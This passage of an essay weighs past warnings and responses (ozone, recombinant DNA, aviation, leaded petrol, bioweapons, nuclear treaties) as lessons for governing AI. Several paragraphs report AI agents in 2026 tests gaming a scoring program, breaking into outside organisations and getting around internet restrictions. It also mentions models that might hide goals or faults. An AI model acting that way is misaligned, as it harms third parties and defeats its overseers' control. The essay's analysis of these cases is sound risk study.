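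These records support rough planning but not a timetable. A government that finishes its defences on the median forecast date has about an even chance of being late, and in practice events have come before most panels' median dates. It should therefore plan for an earlier date and accept that some defences will be ready before anyone needs them.

### Kinds of harm

Two well-known papers describe possible dangers of AI without predicting precisely when they would occur. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Steinhardt and four others, describes five ways a machine-learning system might cause accidents. It might damage things unrelated to its task, do harm while trying out new actions, or fail in surroundings unlike those it was trained in. Its supervisors might be unable to check enough of its work. The system might also find a way to score well without doing what its designers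 wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a cleaning robot might cover a mess instead of removing it.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, is about people who use AI to do harm on purpose. It looked about five years ahead and warned of cheaper and larger cyberattacks, personalised fraud, convincing fake videos, and attacks with drones and other robots.

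In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. During the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

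Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in the same month. Its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests since April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and the company paused some of its work.

The 2016 paper anticipated much of the July attack. Reward hacking is a good description of agents that target the scoring system, and the damage to Hugging Face was a side effect of a task that had nothing to do with the company. The 2018 paper correctly predicted that AI would automate cyberattacks, but it mainly covered intentional attacks, and nobody at OpenAI intended this one. Each paper therefore described only part of the event, and neither described hundreds of agents cooperating through an unauthorised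 message board.

Developers had known about reward hacking for a decade, so the warning came early enough. In 2016, OpenAI published an example in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect points instead of finishing the race. But a developer can know that a fault exists without knowing which test will lead to a break-in at another company. To prevent the attack, OpenAI needed to isolate its agents properly, which it could have done without predicting exactly what they would do.

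A fair assessment also has to count the warnings that haven't come true, such as the 2018 paper's story of a cleaning robot that carries a bomb into a finance ministry. Anyone who lists enough dangers will be right about some, so a list shows foresight only if most of its items happen or if it includes something that others overlooked.

*AI 2027* correctly predicted that training models to write code would make them good at hacking. It was less accurate in predicting that models in public use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", though the AI Futures Project says it is unclear how much users had prompted this.

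### Society's response

Few forecasts of how people and governments will respond to AI have been specific enough to score. One of the clearest is in Epoch AI's survey, where forecasters expected the share of Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem to reach 2 percent by the end of 2025. It reached about 0.6 percent. Some had expected job losses and fears about safety to cause a surge of concern. The forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half.

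They also predicted how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. They gave a 30 percent chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. A question about persuasion could not be resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. Institutions are hard to forecast partly because they can change the rules for judging the forecasts.

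Government action can come sooner than expected. In a 2021 blog post, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that the restrictions came in late 2022, and that the rise in AI propaganda he also expected did not appear. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would run its own project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists that prediction as unresolved. The only forecast it marks as clearly wrong is that open-source models would fade.

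The State of AI Report makes about ten predictions a year on research, business and politics, and grades them itself. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Getting 48 percent fully right could be excellent or poor, depending on how surprising the predictions were.

None of this shows whether anyone can predict how society would respond to a major AI disaster. It is safer to ask governments in advance what they would do in a given situation, and then check whether they have the staff and legal powers to do it.

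### How often alarms are false

If most warnings about technology were false, people would have good reason to ignore a new one. To test this idea, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to find examples of governments acting against health or environmental dangers that did not exist. They collected 88 alleged cases, described in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013).

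Hansen and Tickner accepted a case only if regulators had taken measures against the danger and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the danger was absent. They relied on reviews by international scientific bodies where they could, then on national reviews, and then on journal articles. Their list of cases gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
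| The danger was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the danger | 7 |
| Acting on one risk created or could create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

One false alarm was the 1976 US decision to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The others were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, delays in approving food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Acid rain, which some critics had dismissed, turned out to be a real danger. The fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism was baseless, but Hansen and Tickner did not count it as a false alarm because no regulator had restricted the vaccine.

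Finding only four false alarms among the 88 cases doesn't show that fewer than 5 percent of precautionary rules are unnecessary, because critics of regulation chose the cases, and most came from a few sources, including Wildavsky. Finding the true rate would require a random sample of precautionary rules. But the critics presumably picked examples they thought were strong, so the low number does count against their claim that false alarms are common.

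The verdicts also depend heavily on the standard of proof. If every unsettled case proved harmless, there could be as many as 36 false alarms, or 41 percent. Among the cases that proved clearly real or clearly false, one in eight was false. A rule against a real danger can still cost far more than it is worth, and Hansen and Tickner did not try to measure this. They also required that regulators had acted, which leaves out scares that did harm without regulation. For example, fewer British children were vaccinated after the autism scare.

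So the review gives good reason not to dismiss warnings just because a critic has called earlier ones hysterical. It is weak evidence of how often warnings about AI will be false, since its cases mostly concern chemicals, food and medicine, whose effects scientists could study for decades.

### When to act on a warning

The chance that a warning is true depends on how common the danger is as well as how good the warning system is. Suppose that 5 percent of new AI models can do serious harm. Testers detect the danger in 80 percent of those models, but also wrongly flag 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. The testers give 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so the chance that a warning is true is 40/135, or about 30 percent. If the testers find nothing, the chance that a model is dangerous falls from 5 percent to 10/865, or about 1 percent.

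Acting to prevent a harm is worthwhile when the probability of the harm is greater than the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avoid. For example, the probability that a model will cause harm might be 5 percent before testing and 30 percent after a warning. If delaying the model costs $10 billion and would avoid a loss of $50 billion, the threshold is 20 percent, so the developer should delay after a warning but not before testing. If the delay costs $20 billion, the threshold is 40 percent and one warning isn't enough. If it costs $2 billion, the threshold is 4 percent, and the developer should wait until testers have found the model safe.

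With a threshold of 20 percent, delaying is the right policy even though about 70 percent of the delays will turn out to have been unnecessary. Frequent false alarms therefore don't prove that regulators are too cautious. Very few false alarms may even mean that regulators wait too long, which Hansen and Tickner suspect is one reason they found only four.

A second warning of the same quality would raise the probability from 30 to about 77 percent, but only if it were independent of the first. Two laboratories that use the same test will tend to make the same mistakes. The calculation also requires error rates that nobody has measured well for the most serious AI dangers, partly because those harms haven't happened.

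Acting often prevents only part of the loss. If a delay would prevent only half of the $50 billion in damage, the threshold doubles to 40 percent. A correct warning is much less useful if it arrives after people have downloaded an open-weight model. When the possible loss is human extinction, the threshold is so low that almost any credible warning meets it. The decision then depends mainly on whether the action would work and whether it would create new dangers.

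People can also act in stages. In March 1976, one member of the committee advising on swine flu suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Others thought distributing it would then take too long, and the government went ahead with mass vaccination. Some people who received the vaccine developed a rare nerve disease, and some of them died. Storing the vaccine would have cost money but exposed nobody to its risks unless an epidemic came. Similarly, an AI developer with a weak warning can isolate its tests better or limit who has access to a model, and reserve a long delay for when the evidence is stronger.

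## Warnings that were acted on

Governments and industries have sometimes acted on a warning in time to prevent most of the harm. In the best-known cases, chemists calculated the danger to the ozone layer before anyone had seen damage, biologists worried about genetic engineering experiments before anyone had done them, and aviation investigators learned how to make airlines safer mostly from crashes.

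### The ozone layer

In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they are stable and not toxic. Their stability also lets them reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone, so a single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so losing it would lead to more cases.

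Molina and Rowland relied on laboratory chemistry and measurements showing that CFCs were building up in the air. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. The WMO, the UN's weather agency, dates its first global statement on the risk to 1975 (WMO, 2025). The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers kept using them in other products, and world production later began to grow again.

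In 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40 percent. Existing models had not predicted such a large drop because they left out the icy clouds that speed up ozone destruction over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after the first warning but before scientists had settled whether CFCs had caused the ozone hole. The treaty at first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments required them to stop by 1996 and gave poorer countries until 2010.

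CFC producers had to abandon profitable products, and users had to replace equipment. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed early restrictions, but it was well placed to sell the substitutes. In 1990, rich countries set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs. The fund received a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that it would need at least $1.23 billion for the next three years. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

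The Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. They could not buy CFCs from members, and members could refuse their products if these contained CFCs. This made staying out costly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* notes that the Protocol is one of the few treaties that every country has ratified.

Governments report how much of each chemical they produce and use, and scientists can check the totals by sampling the air. About 2 percent of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere breaks down each year, so if the amount falls by only 1 percent, new emissions must have replaced half of the loss. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues used this kind of reasoning to show that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries reported almost no production.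 Another team traced about half of the rise to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. Foam made with the illegal gas may still be leaking it. In South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track*, Montzka says a large stock could delay the ozone layer's recovery by a few more years.

Detecting a breach doesn't ensure that governments will fix it. Scientists have found more HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty also controls, than countries' reports account for. At the November 2026 meeting, governments encouraged one another to share data voluntarily, but according to the Ozone Secretariat, they could not agree on new monitoring stations or better tools against illegal trade.

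Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The amount of these substances over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the ozone hole appeared. According to WMO, the UN's 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

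A single year shows little about this trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979. The 2026 hole was large mainly because unusually strong winds kept cold air over Antarctica. In The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), the NASA veteran Paul Newman estimates that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their peak. In a 2009 simulation he led of a world without the treaty, where CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year, about two thirds of the world's ozone disappeared by 2065.

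The remedy for ozone depletion is the best example of acting on a forecast, but even it needed later corrections. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. In 2016 governments agreed to cut HFC use by 80 percent by 2047. The treaty also exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators expected this use to shrink and only 0.5 percent of the material to leak. Instead, the use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent leaks. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), this could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

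### Recombinant DNA

A month after Molina and Rowland's paper, the Stanford biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics or spread genes that cause cancer. These experiments took place on ordinary laboratory benches in cities. Nobody had fallen ill, so the warning was based entirely on reasoning about what the new organisms might do.

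Biologists largely complied with the pause. In February 1975, Berg's group and other scientists met at Asilomar in California, where they extended the pause and proposed rules for resuming work. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the proposals into official guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after the letter.

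Researchers bore most of the burden, by delaying experiments and paying for safer laboratories. NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants. It did so after Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval. Private companies had to follow the guidelines only if they took federal money, though many said they would follow them anyway.

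No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research. NIH began to relax its safety guidelines for this work in 1978, and within several years most experiments needed little or no special containment. By 1982, diabetics could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria.

Admirers of Asilomar conclude that scientists can govern dangerous research themselves. In their account, the people who understood the technology best saw a possible danger before it harmed anyone, stopped work even though this hurt their careers somewhat, and resumed when they had suitable precautions. Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser dispute this in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They argue that the scientists' own efforts were only a small part of a longer political process, and point out that almost everyone at Asilomar was a life scientist.

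On the evening that NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on the experiments planned at Harvard and MIT. A citizens' board then met twice a week through the autumn, and the city threatened to ban the research if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. In February 1977, Cambridge adopted an ordinance with stricter requirements than the federal ones, including regular laboratory inspections. Several other cities wrote their own rules. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, which Aidinoff and Kaiser attribute partly to the trust this process created.

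It is plausible that Cambridge's rules helped attract biotechnology companies, but Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted them anyway. The Cambridge case shows that strict local rules don't necessarily drive an industry away, and that experts may underestimate how much checking the public wants. It is much harder to tell whether the extra rules made anyone safer, because the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than people had feared.

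In 1979, for example, NIH researchers reported on bacteria into which they had inserted DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice. The bacteria rarely, if ever, infected mice. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. But genetic engineering can make a germ more dangerous. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for mice added a gene to the mousepox virus and found that the altered virus could kill even vaccinated mice.

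If the early experiments were nearly harmless, the absence of a disaster is no evidence that the precautions worked. The precautions could still have been sensible. If the pause cost $50 million and would have halved the damage from a $1 trillion epidemic, it would have been worthwhile as long as the chance of the epidemic was above one in 10,000, and nobody in 1974 could rule out a chance that high. The biologists also made the pause short and relaxed the rules as they learned more. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that experts will accept a brief, inexpensive delay, but weak evidence that a delay can prevent a catastrophe.

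Restraint is harder when governments want the research for war. In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, and some journals later held papers back. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, Soviet physicists noticed the papers' absence and took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible.

### Civil aviation

Most warnings in aviation come from crashes and near misses. After two Comet airliners broke apart in 1954, British engineers put another Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it, as happens on every flight. The metal split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. The result led manufacturers around the world to change how they designed and tested aircraft.

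People can learn from near misses only if they hear about them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident there. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976, the US government set up a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which removes names from the reports and publishes the lessons. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake usually avoid a penalty. They and other aviation workers have since filed about two million reports.

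The time it took to act ranged from weeks to decades. Within weeks of the TWA crash, US regulators ordered airlines to install devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, and gave them about a year to comply. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, but US rules did not require all large airliners to carry a collision-avoidance system until the end of 1993.

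Airlines and manufacturers pay for such improvements and pass much of the cost on to passengers, but the deaths that came before each improvement were a far greater harm. Because the rules apply to every airline, a careful one doesn't lose business to a cheaper, careless rival.

To check compliance, regulators must certify each new aircraft design before it carries passengers. They also inspect airlines and can ground aircraft. After a crash, flight recorders help investigators reconstruct what happened. In the United States, the investigators work for the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the regulator and can criticise it. They aim to prevent future accidents and do not decide who is liable.

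The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and his colleague Jan Reig Torra calculated that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. This 39-fold drop means the risk halved about every nine years. Investigations and rules account for only part of the improvement, because better engines, navigation and weather forecasts also contributed.

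The Boeing 737 MAX shows how these safeguards can fail. Boeing gave the aircraft software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and left the software out of the pilots' manual. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. In October 2018, a Lion Air crew survived the fault with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The crew did not fully report what had happened, and the next day the same aircraft crashed, killing 189 people.

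The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, another MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and the United States followed two days later. There had been three warnings before the second crash: a near miss, a fatal crash and the FAA's own estimate. The FAA relied too much on Boeing and waited too long to act on a risk it had calculated.

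### What helped, and what AI shares

People often explain these successes by a few favourable conditions:

| Condition | Ozone layer | Recombinant DNA | Aviation | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Only from 1985 | No | Yes | Yes for smaller harms, no for catastrophes |
| Substitutes or ready fixes | Yes, after some years | Yes | Often | For some uses |
| Few producers | Yes | No, but one main funder | Yes, for large aircraft | Yes, for the most capable models |
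| Cheap verification | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Not yet |
| Repeated small failures | No | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the five was fully present in every case, but two broader conditions were. The people who had to change could keep most of what they wanted, whether that was cold food, genetic research or air travel, and someone controlled access to something they needed. The ozone treaty's members controlled trade, NIH controlled grants, and aviation regulators decide who may fly.

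Advanced AI partly meets the first of these requirements. A hospital that wants better diagnoses may be able to use a specialised tool instead of the most capable general model. But a company or government that wants superintelligence for the power it would bring has no safer substitute, just as a state that wants nuclear weapons has none. Restricting access to specialised chips could provide the kind of control that trade restrictions gave the ozone treaty, at least until training became much more efficient.

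Verification is probably the largest difference from the ozone case. CFC-11 from a hidden factory spreads through the whole atmosphere, so scientists thousands of miles away can detect it. A secret training run uses chips and electricity, but so do many other kinds of computing, and it releases nothing that reveals what the model can do. An inspector would need access to the data centre or reliable records from the chips.

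AI most resembles aviation in its repeated smaller failures. Anthropic disclosed its models' breaches only at the end of July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. If someone had noticed the first breach in April and disclosed it, OpenAI would have had a reason to check how well its own tests were isolated. A reporting system like NASA's would suit such incidents. It would help less with a model that concealed its faults until it could do irreparable damage, a problem inspectors do not face when they check aircraft for metal fatigue.

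### The trouble with choosing successes

All three cases are famous because they turned out well, so it is risky to infer the causes of success from them. Suppose people acted on 20 of 100 serious warnings, and substitutes existed in 15 of those 20 cases and in 60 of the 80 cases where nobody acted. The 20 successes alone would make substitutes seem important, even though people acted on 20 percent of warnings with or without them.

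Success that looks like the result of good policy can also be partly luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, observed that industry might easily have developed similar products with bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone much faster, so the world could have faced a severe ozone hole everywhere in the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to explain it.

Decisions within a single case are easier to compare, because the danger and many of the people involved stay the same. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans four years after the first warning, when manufacturers could easily switch to other gases or pumps. The CFCs in refrigerators had no equally simple replacement, and limits on them took much longer. In aviation, engineers had already invented the ground-warning device when regulators ordered it, but a reliable collision-avoidance system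 took decades to develop. Public pressure also mattered, since consumers could give up spray cans more easily than refrigerators.

People seem to act on warnings fastest when a remedy already exists. Developers know how to isolate a test from the internet, though they have sometimes done it badly. But they can't yet reliably read a model's goals, so a warning about hidden goals is likely to bring a slower response than one about a badly isolated test, even if the hidden goals are more dangerous.

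## Warnings that failed, and caution that did harm

People don't always use a remedy they already have. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead prevented engine knock, a fault in how fuel burns that limits an engine's power. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, shows from company memos that the researchers already knew alcohol could do the same job. But their manager, Thomas Midgley, calculated in 1923 that lead could earn about $36 million a year, and leaded petrol went on sale that February.

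### Leaded petrol

Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1922, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. One of the service's directors objected that an investigation might take a year, and recommended relying on industry data. When the Surgeon General asked what the companies knew, Midgley replied that they had no experimental data but expected the average street to have too little lead to detect.

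General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the fuel. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, trace how the contract changed. In September 1923, the Bureau was fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924, it had to send its manuscripts to the company for comment. Two months later, the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors had helped to create, asked for and got the right to approve them, so the Bureau could no longer publish a result that Ethyl disliked.

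In October 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and convulse. Of the 49 people there, five died and 35 became severely ill. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded gasoline. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that it had found no danger to the public. Critics pointed out that it had kept its test animals in well-ventilated cages, where lead dust could not build up.

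At a government conference in May 1925, an Ethyl representative called the additive an "apparent gift of God", and industry speakers said there was no alternative. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson wanted a ban until someone proved the fuel harmless. He predicted that nearly everyone would be using it "before the public and the government awaken to the situation". Most of the public health experts thought a ban would be unfair without proof of harm. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated.

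The committee took seven months and studied 252 men, of whom 134 drove or serviced cars that used leaded petrol. It found "no good grounds" for a ban. But if the fuel had made one in 100 such men visibly ill during the study, there was a 26 percent chance of seeing no cases among the 134 (0.99^134 ≈ 0.26). If it had made one in 1,000 ill, the chance was 87 percent. The study also couldn't show what the fuel would do to children or to anyone who breathed its fumes for decades.

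The committee recognised many of these limits and urged Congress to pay for longer studies, but nobody carried them out. For the next 40 years, most research on lead came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, and his associates. Kehoe held that some lead in the body was natural and that lead did no harm below a threshold, which he put at 60 micrograms per decilitre of blood for children. US health authorities now act on levels of 3.5 micrograms per decilitre.

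Kehoe's main challenger was the geochemist Clair Patterson, who was trying to measure the age of the Earth when he found lead contaminating everything in his laboratory. He realised that earlier researchers had mistaken typical modern levels of lead for natural ones, and in 1965 he argued that pollution was poisoning the public. He lost research funding and nearly lost his job, but later measurements of Arctic ice supported him. The United States issued its first health-based limit on lead in petrol in December 1973. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the limit, stress in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009) how much they relied on independent scientists.

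Japan became the first country to ban leaded petrol completely, in 1986, according to Our World in Data. In 2002, 117 countries still used it. Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021, 96 years after Henderson's warning.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead, or 2.6 per person. They used children's blood samples from 1976 onwards, inferred earlier lead levels from petrol consumption, and applied published estimates of how many IQ points a child loses at each level. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points. The total includes losses from lead in paint and pipes, although petrol was the main source for most of the period.

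Estimates of deaths are less certain. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) says the worldwide ban prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. That figure comes from a 2011 study by Thomas Hatfield and Peter Tsai (named in NRDC's *United Nations Declares Victory in Global Eradication of Leaded Gasoline*, 2011). Most deaths from lead are thought to come from heart disease. Center for Global Development's *Does Lead Exposure Really Kill Five Million People Per Year?* found only two studies that could separate lead's effect on adult deaths from the effects of poverty and other causes, and both found large effects. The toll is probably enormous, but the estimates vary widely: at the average blood lead level in poorer countries, lead might raise the risk of dying from heart disease by 10 to 90 percent.

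### A treaty without inspectors

Under the ban on biological weapons, each government had to trust that its rivals were complying too. The United States gave up its own programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain proposed a treaty. According to Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then negotiated the final wording with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, but it did not provide any inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

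At about the same time, Soviet leaders decided to build a much larger biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how it used genetic engineering, which biologists elsewhere briefly paused in 1974, to make germs more useful as weapons. The programme had five military sites, and nearly 50 institutes and factories took part under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the programme's full scale only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the country had broken the treaty, but Russian officials later denied it.

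Distrust was one reason for the programme. Soviet officials appear to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed the United States was still making such weapons, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The United States had stopped but had no accepted way to prove it. Ambition was another. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and Zilinskas says scientists appealed to the military's interests to get support for genetic engineering.

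Inspections could have exposed Soviet cheating and reassured Moscow about the United States. They would have been far from perfect, because the tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a small plant is easy to hide. But hiding the purpose of some 50 institutes from regular inspectors would have been much harder.

Negotiators spent years drafting a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Members did not agree to discuss verification again until 2022, when they set up a working group. By August 2026, the group had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5 percent of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Its last session is scheduled for 7–11 December, but even a successful session would not create inspectors. According to CBW Events, members agree that a conference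 in 2027 should set up another working group to discuss compliance and verification.

The convention has still done some good. No government openly claims a right to biological weapons, and a government that wants them has to hide the work from most of its own scientists and officials. Secrecy makes such a programme slower and more expensive, but the Soviet case shows that a determined state can run one anyway.

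### How much the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved

In June 1945, a committee of scientists working on the American atomic bomb, chaired by James Franck, urged the government not to use it on Japan without warning. In what became known as the Franck Report, the committee predicted that a surprise attack would start an arms race. It thought other countries might need three or four years to catch up. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place and then seeking international control. The government's scientific advisers replied that they could not suggest a demonstration likely to end the war. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

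The United States did propose international control. Under the Baruch Plan, which it presented to the United Nations in June 1946, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto.

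The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether inspections or disarmament should come first. Starting with inspections would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own work and open its territory while the United States still had the only bombs. If disarmament came first, the United States would lose its advantage before it could check what the Soviet Union was building. More accurate forecasts of the arms race would not have solved this problem.

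Secrecy didn't prevent the race either. Issues in Science and Technology reports that spies in the wartime project helped the Soviet Union build its bomb, and suggests that excessive secrecy may have sped up the race. By the mid-1980s, the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads.

Far fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than many people feared. In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Today there are nine. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, the five countries that had tested a bomb by 1967 promised to pursue disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted international inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

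Six countries had built nuclear weapons in the 25 years before the treaty, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has any. Only four more have built them in the 56 years since: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa later dismantled its bombs. The spread of nuclear weapons slowed a great deal, but the timing alone doesn't show that the treaty slowed it.

Many countries that joined the treaty had little wish for a bomb. Sweden had largely abandoned its plans by 1968. The United States gave others reasons to hold back. It promised to defend West Germany and Japan, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end secret nuclear work. The treaty failed to stop some of the governments most determined to build a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, Iraq and Libya joined but violated it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested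 a bomb in 2006. Kennedy's number may also have been too high, since he gave it while trying to win support for a ban on nuclear tests.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to adjust for the kinds of country that tend to join such treaties, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that the treaty itself had some effect, although no statistical method can fully capture a government's private intentions.

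The treaty probably helped most in combination with other pressures. A country could give up the bomb more safely if inspectors were checking its neighbours, and the United States could ask an ally to honour a promise instead of making a new demand. The treaty therefore deserves a real share of the credit for there being nine nuclear powers instead of 20, but there is no sound way to calculate how much.

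### Nuclear power and coal

Caution can also do harm when the danger is real, a cost that Hansen and Tickner's review of false alarms did not measure.

Nuclear power is the clearest example of caution that did harm. Our World in Data estimates that coal kills about 24.6 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and that nuclear power kills about 0.03, including deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. The coal figure comes from European power stations, and the rate is lower for the cleanest plants and higher for the dirtiest.

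The nuclear figure depends on how many people Chernobyl killed, and estimates range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. The world's reactors have produced about 100,000 terawatt-hours, so a toll of 60,000, near the top of the range, would add 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour. Coal would still be about 40 times as deadly as nuclear power.

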